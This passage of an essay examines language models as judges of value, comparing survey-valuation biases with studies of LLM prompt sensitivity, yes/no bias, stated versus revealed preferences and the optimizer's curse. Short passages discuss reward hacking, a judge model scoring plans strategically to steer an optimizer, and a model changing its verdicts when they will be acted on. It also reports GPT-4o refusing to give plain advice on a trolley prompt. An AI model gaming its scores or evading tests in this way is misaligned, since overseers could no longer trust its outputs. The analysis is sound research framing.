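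In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 201 comparisons of willingness to accept with willingness to pay. Willingness to accept was on average 7.17 times willingness to pay, with a median ratio of 2.6, and they could not detect a difference in this ratio between real and hypothetical transactions. A 2014 meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt was less clear on whether the ratio differs, but willingness to accept was higher in both settings. Someone who wants a single value for a wetland therefore has to choose between asking about gaining it and asking about losing it, and the answers may differ severalfold.

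The order of the questions also matters. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen, people valued a pack of orange juice at C$2.40 when it came first and at C$1.67 when it came after larger bundles that included the same juice. The bundles were alternatives to one another, so nobody had already spent money or acquired juice before valuing the last one. Participants also had a reason to answer honestly, because the experimenters drew a price at random and anyone who had named at least that much bought the goods at the drawn price.

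In a preference reversal, people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Most people chose the safer bet when they saw the two together, but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Later work found the same pattern with public goods. People tended to put a higher price on consumer goods when they valued each item alone, but to prefer environmental improvements when they compared the two directly.

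### Whether a preference exists before the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than report one they already had. Few people have a price in mind for a bet or a river, so they work one out from whatever the question makes prominent. Someone naming a selling price for a bet starts from the size of the prize and doesn't adjust enough for the odds, while someone choosing between two bets gives more weight to the odds.

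Alternatively, people may have stable preferences and report them with error, as the random utility models described earlier assume. But purely random error should produce reversals in both directions, and the reversals with bets mostly go in one direction. A defender of stable preferences therefore has to add a systematic bias for each type of question, such as a tendency for selling prices to overstate long shots. That position is coherent, but even if the Grand Canyon flows have a true value, we can't tell from the figures of $91, $46 and $32 which format came closest to it.

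In a 1990 article on preference reversals, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of people's values to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the third view.

As with the adding-up test, defenders of surveys reply that people are just as inconsistent when they spend real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals among casino patrons betting their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the finding but reproduced it. In a study of wind power, people donated an average of $86 when asked to accept or refuse a set amount, but $36 when they chose an amount from a list. Poe concludes that economists should judge a survey by whether it matches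 what people do, rather than a theory of ideal choice. He counts the anomalies that surveys share with real choices as a strength of the method.

The $86 and the $36 were both real donations to the same cause, so hypothetical questions alone don't explain the anomalies. Observing behaviour instead of using surveys would not give a stable figure either.

### Flights and hotel rooms

A language model computes its answer from the exact text of the prompt, including line breaks and invisible characters. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a 2024 working paper since updated with newer models, Mohammadi measured how much this matters when researchers use models in place of consumers. Four models chose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect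 the results. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered that probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from about 92% to 59%.

Mohammadi picked those two cases because they were striking, but the paper also compares ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, with a $150 change in the price of one flight. It divides the combined effect among the changes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each change adds over every order in which they could be made. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the edits together had a larger share of the effect than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For two Gemma models, the price change had the larger share on three quarters of the questions.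 These totals ignore direction, so edits with opposite effects add up instead of canceling out, and a typical rewording would move the answer less than the totals suggest.

The models could read the prices. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models gave it a probability above 90%. Formatting matters mainly when the options are close, which is also when the score is most important for optimization.

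The same sensitivity appears in estimates of what features are worth. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms for a traveller. They fitted a model in which each feature k adds a fixed amount βₖ to a room's utility and each extra dollar of price changes it by a negative amount β_price, so that

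WTPₖ = −βₖ / β_price.

This is the price increase that would exactly cancel the feature's appeal. The researchers then repeated all the choices with the two rooms in the opposite order. The table gives both estimates in Hong Kong dollars, next to estimates from an earlier study of hotel guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 | 771 |
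| Club access | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 | 122 |
| One floor higher | 8, then 28 | 11, then 4 | 11, then 11 | 22 |

Swapping the order of the rooms changed some estimates threefold and others hardly at all. Some of this change is ordinary estimation error, since GPT-4o's first estimate for the view was not reliably different from zero. Paraphrasing the question had similar effects, with Gemini's estimates changing the least and Llama's the most. Reusens and colleagues also tried several smaller models but dropped them, partly because the models kept picking whichever room came first.

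The length of a description had a larger effect. The original prompt mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. Without those details, the value of club access fell by almost half on average in all three models. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of the difference reflects the amenities themselves, because breakfast and a sunset are worth something. But the hotel is the same in each case, and whoever writes the description decides how much detail the judge model is given.

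Similar problems affect questions about values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the presentation, by reversing the list of answers or asking for the answer's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in how people answered.

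### Yes, no and refusing to answer

Some question formats push the answer in a particular direction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where a utilitarian calculation conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. A second study with 474 people found the same bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

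404 Media illustrated the second bias with the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might say "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. Used as a value function, it would rate both actions as bad. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. If so, the biases are side effects of making a helpful product and were not learned from human moral writing.

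*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that asking each question both ways and comparing the answers isn't enough to identify a bias. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the word "yes", its position in the list and the verdict it expresses are tied together, so a single reversal can't separate their effects. Huang varied them independently across twenty dilemmas, ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the words and their positions. But several of the newest models showed almost no difference on the ordinary check and still favored one kind of verdict, by up to 0.42 on Huang's measure. Swapping words, positions or labels could not have revealed this. Asking the models to reason changed the biases but didn't remove them.

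A model can also have a low rate of "yes" because it often doesn't answer. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated a study in which GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert a runaway trolley, which would kill one person to save several. The original prompt mentioned the problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17%, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. It said "yes" every time when Himmelreich described the scenario in full, and 99% of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, so the original low rate reflected its caution about giving advice.

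The answers also varied by date. Nine days before that test, the same version of GPT-4o had answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which would not alter the model itself.

Leaving out a neutral answer can create the opposite problem, making the model express an opinion when it would otherwise have expressed none. GPT-4o, for example, ranked countries only after the "No preference" option was removed. Khan and colleagues infer that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", and Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded nearly the same about people. The result is also compatible with a weak but stable preference that a five-point scale is too coarse to register. That second explanation would be more plausible if the ranking stayed the same across many forced-choice wordings, whereas a ranking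 that changed with each wording would be a product of the question.

### Moral value in judgments of grammar and price

A model's ratings of one kind of value may also be affected by another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that varied independently in how moral the described act was and how many grammatical errors the sentence contained. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in most of the open-weight models the two were clearly correlated (0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, though the sentence has no errors. It gave an error-free sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. The closed models didn't show this effect.

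The closed models' ratings of economic value did track price. Cho and colleagues took acts that people had rated for morality and added objects of known price to the background, such as a $25 watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated with the retail price at 0.61, but they also correlated with the morality of the act at 0.46. Morality affected Qwen2.5 7B's ratings more than price did.

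The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on grammar. The models rated the economic value of each sentence, and a model could reasonably rate a donated kidney as having economic value of its own. The researchers compared the ratings with retail prices, not with ratings from people, who might have made the same mistake. But an experiment on the models' internal activity supports the researchers' reading. When they reversed the part of that activity that tracked morality, the correlation between Qwen's ratings of economic value and retail prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

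The confusion ran in one direction, since bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected the moral ratings, which matched people's closely. So a judge model asked whether an act is right may be fairly safe from this problem. The risk is greater for a value function that combines separate scores, such as moral acceptability and economic benefit. If the economic score already includes some moral approval, the total counts that approval twice.

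### What averaging removes

A natural response to all this is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers. To see what this achieves, suppose that an outcome has a true value v, and write the judge model's answer to wording k on attempt r as

yₖᵣ = v + b + wₖ + eₖᵣ.

Here b is a bias common to every wording, wₖ is the effect of that particular wording, and eₖᵣ is the randomness of a single attempt. Suppose the last two average out to zero over many wordings and attempts, with standard deviations σ_w and σ_e. The average over K wordings with R attempts each then has an expected value of v + b and a variance of

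σ_w²/K + σ_e²/(KR).

Repeating one prompt reduces only the second term. If wording typically moves a score by 10 points, a researcher who asks the same question a thousand times will still be off by about 10 points, and may be misled by how steady the answers look. Averaging over 25 wordings would cut this error to 2 points. Adding wordings does not change b, so if v is 60 and b is 15, the average will approach 75 rather than 60.

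Mohammadi tested a sales cue and found that its effect was noise in one model but consistent in two others. Under the original wording, writing that a flight costs "only" $200 raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing it. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 combinations of the ten small edits. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The average effect was close to zero, so the apparent framing effect was noise for this model. In both Gemma models, "only" made the cheaper flight less attractive under nearly every wording, so averaging across wordings would have preserved the effect.

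A bias that adds the same amount to every outcome does no harm to comparisons, because the difference between the scores of outcomes x and y is

v(x) − v(y) + b(x) − b(y),

and equal biases cancel. The harmful ones favour some outcomes over others. A simple lean towards "no" largely disappears if a researcher asks each question both ways, although the two answers may then cancel and leave no information. Omission bias remains, because leaving the call is the active option in both versions of the question. It would lower the score of every plan that requires someone to act.

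It can also be hard to tell a bias from a legitimate response. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about each moral dilemma 60 times, using three question forms and both orders of the answers. They then added context by spelling out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of "your family". Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, even after averaging across question forms and answer orders. People in a small survey shifted by similar amounts, though they responded most to family and the models responded most to benefits. Rewording the questions can't show whether the response to "family" is a bias, because that depends on what the researcher wants from the model. It should respond to the word when predicting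 what a parent would do, but not when scoring outcomes impartially.

Averaging also requires deciding which wordings to include. Across Himmelreich's four versions of the trolley question, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14%, 14%, 100% and 99% of the time. The average, 57%, is far from the rate for any single version, and it would have been different if he had written more prompts of one type. Agreement across wordings doesn't prove good judgment either. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to nearly every version, including one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

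### What there is to recover

If stable preferences exist and answers measure them with error, then v in the equation is a real quantity. Asking more and better questions should bring the score closer to v, and the remaining task is to find and subtract the biases. Some evidence supports this view. When Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a separate model record them, the results agreed well with ratings on a graded scale (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that much of the yes-or-no bias comes from the format and that the models have a steadier underlying judgment. But the two methods could also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for inaction.

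If preferences are constructed, v is undefined until someone fixes the procedure for asking. Using more wordings would then only give a more precise average of the answers to those wordings. The designer of a value function would have to defend the choice of procedure on other grounds, for instance that it gives the judge relevant facts and time to reason. Two designers with equally defensible procedures could get different scores for the same outcome without either making an error. Copying people's answers wouldn't settle which procedure to use, because those answers also depend on how the question is asked.

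The constructed view need not apply to every comparison. All four of Mohammadi's models preferred a flight that was better in one respect and no worse in the other, and GPT-4o never approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, however Himmelreich phrased the question. In such cases, every reasonable procedure may give the same ranking, in which case a true order exists on either view. But when a cheap, slow flight is compared with an expensive, fast one, there may be no fact about which is better until someone asks. A value function still has to assign a number to each flight, and the optimizer will act on any difference between the numbers even if there is no such fact.

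## Whether stated values match what is done

The wording of a question can change a stated value even when people spend real money. A separate problem arises when no money changes hands, because people may say they would pay a sum that they would refuse to hand over. Economists call this hypothetical bias and usually measure it as a ratio:

H = average stated payment / average actual payment.

If H is 1, people on average pay what they said they would. If H is 2, they say twice what they pay.

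### How large the gap is

To measure H, experimenters need a good they can deliver. They might ask one group what it would pay for an electric juicer and give a similar group the chance to buy one. The buyers also need a reason to reveal what the juicer is worth to them. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding more than the juicer is worth risks winning at too high a price, and bidding less risks missing a good deal, so bidders do best to bid exactly what it is worth to them. If hypothetical bids average $12 and real ones average $8, H is 1.5. Researchers can't test the *Exxon Valdez* survey this way, because they can't sell a household its own share of an intact coastline.

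Several teams have pooled the experiments. List and Gallet (*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, 2001) gathered the early ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, 2005) kept only those that asked for the stated and actual payments in the same way. Penn and Hu (*Understanding hypothetical bias*, 2018) assembled the largest set, and Crane (*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, 2018) reported their main figures in an article for Ohio State University, where Hu was a professor. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, 2019) were mainly interested in health policy. Schmidt and Bijmolt (*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, 2020) left out public goods. Atozou,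 Tamini and colleagues (*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, 2020) used a statistical model that allows for similarities between results from the same study.

| Review | Studies | Comparisons | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 132 | 908 | almost 2 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 | 159 | 3.2, or 1.79 after weighting by precision |
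| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 |

A few extreme results raise these averages. Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of only 1.35, with a range of 0.76 to 25.08 and a standard deviation of 3.52. Their ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Atozou and colleagues found a median of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 2.44. In a typical experiment, people overstate what they would pay by about 40%, but in a few they overstate it many times over. Murphy and colleagues could find no pattern in the extreme cases.

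The reviews also disagree about what makes the gap larger. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods, where choice-based methods overstated payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions. The two reviews also reached opposite conclusions about the effect of asking the same people for both hypothetical and real payments. Kanya and colleagues found that the hypothetical and real surveys in a pair often differed in ways besides payment, so some of the measured gap may not come from the lack of real payment.

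Murphy and colleagues found a larger gap between stated and actual payments for more valuable goods, as did Schmidt and Bijmolt. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated payment of $7.18 predicts an actual one of $3.89, so the ratio H is 1.84. A stated payment of $26.55 predicts an actual one of $10.24, so H is 2.59. Part of this trend could be an artefact, because exaggeration itself raises a study's stated payments. But if the trend is real, dividing every answer by the same number won't correct the bias.

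### When honesty is the best answer

In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) asked what a self-interested person would gain from each possible answer to a survey question. Their approach differs from two extreme views described by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012). Some researchers treat survey answers as truthful however the question is asked, while others dismiss them on the grounds that the answers have no consequences.

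Their theory depends on whether a question is consequential, meaning that respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should improve a river from Q₀ to Q₁ at a cost of c to every household, and that one more "yes" raises the chance of adoption by δ. In the notation used earlier for willingness to pay, answering "yes" instead of "no" changes a respondent's expected utility by

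δ·[u(M − c, Q₁) − u(M, Q₀)].

The bracket is positive exactly when the respondent's willingness to pay is more than c. People who value the improvement at more than its cost should therefore answer "yes", and everyone else "no", as long as δ is above zero, however small. If δ is zero, both answers have the same effect on the respondent, and economic theory does not predict which one they will give.

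Carson adds two conditions. Payment must be compulsory for everyone if the programme goes ahead, whatever they answered. The answer also must not affect later offers, because someone who expects a cheaper version to follow might reject a programme that is worth its cost. Binding referendums have to meet the same conditions.

Asking for the most a person would pay doesn't give them the same reason to be honest, because their best answer depends on how they think the government will use it. Suppose two people expect a $20 tax if the improvement is adopted, whatever amounts they name, and think higher answers make adoption more likely. The one who values the improvement at $50 should name an enormous sum, and the one who values it at $10 should answer zero. If they instead expect to pay whatever they name, both have a reason to name too little and hope that others will cover the cost, as the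 economist Paul Samuelson predicted in 1954.

A choice among three options can also reward dishonesty. *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves's later commentary on their theory, gives the example of a respondent who likes option C best, the status quo A second and option B least. If C seems to have too little support to win, the respondent may do better by choosing A to stop B.

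The theory also explains why people pledge more to charity than they give. Someone who wants a wetland restored has an incentive to say in a survey that they would donate, which encourages the charity to launch an appeal, and then to let others pay. The wetland's value to them lies between the pledge and the donation, so Carson and Groves object to treating the whole difference as survey error. They consider most experiments on hypothetical bias "completely useless" for judging consequential surveys, because the experimenters tell one group that its answers will have no effect.

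### Evidence on surveys that count

If Carson and Groves are right, the gap should shrink when people think their answers matter. Crane reports that in the studies Penn and Hu reviewed, emphasizing the importance of honest answers reduced the gap by 95%, while warning people about the bias reduced it by 41%. This is encouraging, but telling people their honesty is important is not quite the same as convincing them they may have to pay. The evidence may also be thin, since only 17 of the results Atozou and colleagues collected came from surveys with an explicit question about consequences.

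Carson relies more on comparisons with behaviour outside the laboratory. He and his co-authors collected 616 comparisons between contingent valuation surveys and estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish. The survey figure averaged 0.89 times the behavioural one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.96, and the median ratio was 0.75. If anything, the surveys gave slightly lower values. But the behavioural figures are also estimates, and they exist only for goods that people use, so these comparisons can't show whether people overstate the value of a coast they will never visit.

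In a few American cases, researchers compared a survey with a real ballot that used nearly the same wording. The results were close, and the surveys understated support when researchers counted "don't know" as "no". This is good evidence that people vote as they say they will, though people could make the same error in both, such as treating the stated cost as a hint about what the programme is worth.

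An incentive to answer honestly also doesn't help people who don't know what something is worth to them. In the orange juice experiment described earlier, participants lost money if they misstated their values, yet they valued the same juice differently depending on when they were asked. The incentive in a survey is much weaker, because one answer among thousands barely affects the outcome. Respondents have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to think hard. Even a truthful "yes" at $30 shows only that the person would pay at least $30. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that estimates from single yes-or-no questions can be imprecise and unreliable.

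In theory, a carefully designed survey vote can remove one reason for a false answer, and comparisons with behaviour suggest that it often does. This limited defence of surveys doesn't extend to the bare questions that researchers usually put to language models.

### Rewards that models say they prefer

A judge model could show a gap between stated values and actions in three ways. Its verdicts might not match its own actions. They might match what people say rather than what people do, because it was trained on what people wrote. Or they might change if the prompt indicates that someone will act on them. These possibilities are not equally important in Barnett's proposal, because the judge only scores outcomes and another system acts.

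Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models act on their own preferences. After ranking the preferences of seven models, they asked each model to produce an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

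The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the results, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

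The models could produce better work, and the panel could recognize it. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the model to do its best without changing the reward, its text won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When winning would fund something harmful, the model's text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no cause attached.

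Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of preferences is not evidence that a model wants the outcomes it prefers. Their results fit that conclusion, but there are other explanations. A model trained to be helpful may make the same effort whatever the reward, even if it prefers some rewards to others. The harmful causes did affect the writing, but the researchers had picked causes that models had probably been trained to avoid. The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real, in which case the reward had no more consequence for them than a hypothetical survey has for a person.

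An earlier study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) by Katarina Slama and colleagues, had more mixed results. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

If a judge model only has to score outcomes, it doesn't matter much whether good outcomes make it work harder, because it can score them accurately without being motivated by them. The finding about donation advice is more relevant, because advice about where money should go is itself a judgment. It suggests that preferences measured with artificial choices can also influence a model's recommendations.

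The lack of motivation matters more if the same model also makes plans or carries them out. It might accurately judge an outcome to be bad and still cause it. Yudkowsky emphasized this problem of whether an AI cares about human values, and Barnett's claim did not cover it.

### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

Another kind of mismatch matters even for a model that only judges and never acts. A model might rank honesty above privacy when asked about the two values in general, but favour privacy in most cases where they conflict. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in 24 models. They measured stated preferences by having each model compare 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, in pairs. They measured what they call revealed preferences from the model's choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They calculated the rank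 correlation ρ between the two orderings, which is 1 if the orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation between the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to pick a side in both, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose considerably when the researchers let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

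Mahajan and colleagues think the neutral options removed weak preferences from the abstract ranking and left the strong ones, which predicted the forced choices better. This is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that forced choices can turn indifference into an apparent preference. The low correlations are harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, leaving few decisive choices from which to build a ranking. A correlation near zero could mean that a model's choices contradict its stated values, or only that it made too few decisive choices to tell.

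Giving a model its own ranking of values as an instruction didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested.

Calling the choices in the dilemmas "revealed" preferences stretches the economists' term, because the models were answering questions about imaginary situations and their choices had no consequences. The study therefore compares two kinds of stated preference, one general and one specific. This may be the more useful comparison for a judge model, because an optimizer will give it specific plans to score. A designer who approves a model because it ranks honesty highly in the abstract still knows little about how it will score a plan that involves a convenient lie.

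### What people say and what they choose

A language model's scores could misrepresent human values because people don't always describe their values accurately. Models learn from product reviews, opinion surveys and arguments about what matters, and some of this text describes what people would like to think they value. But models also learn from sales figures, diaries and complaints about bad purchases, which record what people did. It isn't clear which kind of evidence a model draws on when asked how good an outcome is.

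If models do copy people's exaggerations, the harm depends on how much the exaggeration varies between outcomes. If H were 2 for every outcome, all rankings would stay the same, but an optimizer would still make mistakes when it compared a benefit with a real cost. For example, it would approve a programme that costs each household $15 because people say it is worth $20, even though they would really pay $10.

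An uneven bias can also reverse rankings. Suppose people say they would pay $30 for a wetland and $18 for a sports centre, but would really pay $10 and $12. H is 3 for the wetland and 1.5 for the sports centre, so a judge that copied what people say would prefer the wetland, and one that copied what they pay would prefer the sports centre. In general, if people would actually pay more for y than for x, the stated ranking is reversed when

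H(x)/H(y) > W(y)/W(x),

where W is what people would actually pay. The wide spread of H across experiments is therefore more worrying for a judge model than its average.

The reviews don't consistently find more exaggeration about admirable public causes than about things people buy for themselves. Atozou and colleagues found a median H of 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones, and earlier reviews disagreed about which kind has the larger bias. A tenth of the ratios were above 4.02 for public goods and above 3.69 for private ones, so the variation within each kind is much larger than the typical difference between them. A designer therefore can't correct a judge model's scores just by lowering the scores of outcomes that sound admirable.

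The close agreement described earlier between models and people doesn't show whether models have copied this bias, because the human answers were hypothetical too. People who chose between the life stories didn't have to live either life, and participants in the Moral Machine experiment were judging imagined crashes.

Experiments that compare what one group says it would pay for a good with what another group actually pays offer a more direct test. A researcher could describe such an experiment to a model and ask it to predict what each group would offer. If the model predicted $12 for the hypothetical group and $8 for the buyers, it would have learned that stated and actual payments differ, and a designer could choose which figure to use. The researcher could then ask the model what the good is worth, without mentioning either group, and see which figure the answer is closer to. The experiments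 would have to be new, since published results may be in the model's training data.

Actual payments aren't necessarily a better guide to value than what people say, even if a model could predict those payments perfectly. Someone who says that clean water for strangers is important but gives nothing may be exaggerating, short of money or waiting for others to pay. Of these, only exaggeration makes the statement a poor guide to what the person values. A model trained to match payments would treat poverty and free-riding as signs that people don't care.

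### Verdicts that someone will act on

Researchers usually test models with questions that have no consequences, whereas an optimizer would act on the answers. If a judge model detected this difference and changed its verdicts as a result, the tests would poorly predict its behavior in use.

Carson and Groves's theory gives no reason to expect a model to answer more honestly when its answers have consequences, though a person might. The incentive in their formula comes from the respondent's own stake in the result, so a model with no stake gains nothing from either answer, however likely the answer is to count. If a model did have preferences about the outcome, a single yes-or-no question would give it a reason to reveal its own preferences truthfully, but the designer wants to know what is good for people.

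Most scoring procedures wouldn't provide even that incentive. If an optimizer carries out the highest-rated of a hundred plans, a judge that cared about the result would do best to give its favourite plan 10 and the rest 0. The optimizer may also use each answer to decide what to propose next, which violates the condition that an answer must not affect later offers. Zhou and Ackerman's results make such strategic scoring seem less likely in the models they tested, since the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't affect the models' work. But the study measured writing quality, and a model could distort a score without extra effort.

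Training in caution could also make a model's verdicts depend on whether they have consequences. GPT-4o often avoided saying whether a user should pull the lever in the trolley problem, but readily said that pulling it was permissible. A model told that a program will carry out its verdict might similarly be less likely to approve anything drastic. Such caution might be welcome, but the optimizer would then receive different scores from those measured in testing.

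A simple experiment could test whether a model's scores depend on how they will be used. Researchers would ask the model to score the same outcomes after telling it that its answers will be discarded, considered by a person, or acted on at once by a program. Zhou and Ackerman varied the reward for good writing, and Mahajan and colleagues varied the permitted answers, but neither team varied whether anyone would act on the model's judgments.

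The analysis would have to compare the differences between outcomes' scores as well as the average scores. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about experiments on people, where a measure can have the same average with real and hypothetical stakes even though the stakes change the differences between experimental conditions. Similarly, a judge model's average score could stay the same while one plan's score rose and another's fell, which might change the plan the optimizer chooses.

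## What optimization does to each distortion

An optimizer may score thousands of outcomes and act on the highest-scoring one. Ford and colleagues describe several small systems that already do this, including LILO, which fits a utility scale to a language model's judgments and uses it to search for better options. Acting on the top score changes which errors matter, because the top-scoring outcomes tend to be ones the judge model has overrated.

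### Three meanings of "amplify"

The common warning that optimization amplifies the errors in a score can mean three things. The winning score may overstate the winner's true value by a larger amount. Error may make up a larger share of the winning score. Or the optimizer may choose a worse outcome.

Suppose a short search finds an outcome that scores 10 but is worth 8, and a longer search finds one that scores 20. If the second outcome is worth 16, the overstatement has doubled from 2 to 4, but error is still a fifth of the score, and the longer search was clearly worthwhile. If the second outcome is worth only 10, error is half its score, but it is still better than the first. The longer search does harm only if the second outcome is worth less than 8.

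Researchers who train language models on a judge's scores call the harmful case "reward hacking." *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into the true reward, a bias and random noise. It defines reward hacking as optimization that increases the bias while the true reward stays flat or falls.

### Random error and the optimizer's curse

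Suppose the judge model gives an outcome of true value V the score J = V + e, where e is a random error unrelated to V. The expected true value of an outcome with score j is then

j · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_e²),

if V and e both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_V and σ_e. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived a more general version of this formula. If both standard deviations are 1, half of any high score is error on average. The table shows what happens as the optimizer searches more outcomes.

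| Outcomes searched | Winning score | Winner's true value | True value of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects even an unbiased judge, because the errors average zero across all 100 outcomes but the winner is more likely than the others to have been scored too high. As the search widens, the overstatement grows from 1.1 to 2.7, but error still makes up half of the winning score and the true value keeps rising. With a judge like this, the designer should search as widely as is practical and discount the winning score.

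Making the judge more accurate can improve the result as much as searching many more outcomes. Halving the standard deviation of the judge's error raises the true value of the outcome it rates highest out of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. With the original judge, the optimizer would have to search about 800 outcomes to do as well.

These results depend on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are on a bell curve. Such errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose V is as before, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x². The winner among 100 outcomes then typically scores about 12, and an outcome with that score has an expected true value of about 0.26. The winner among 10,000 typically scores about 120, and an outcome with that score has an expected true value of about 0.03. No outcome in the search is likely to be worth much more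 than 4, so a score of 120 is almost entirely error. In this case, the longer search makes things worse in all three senses.

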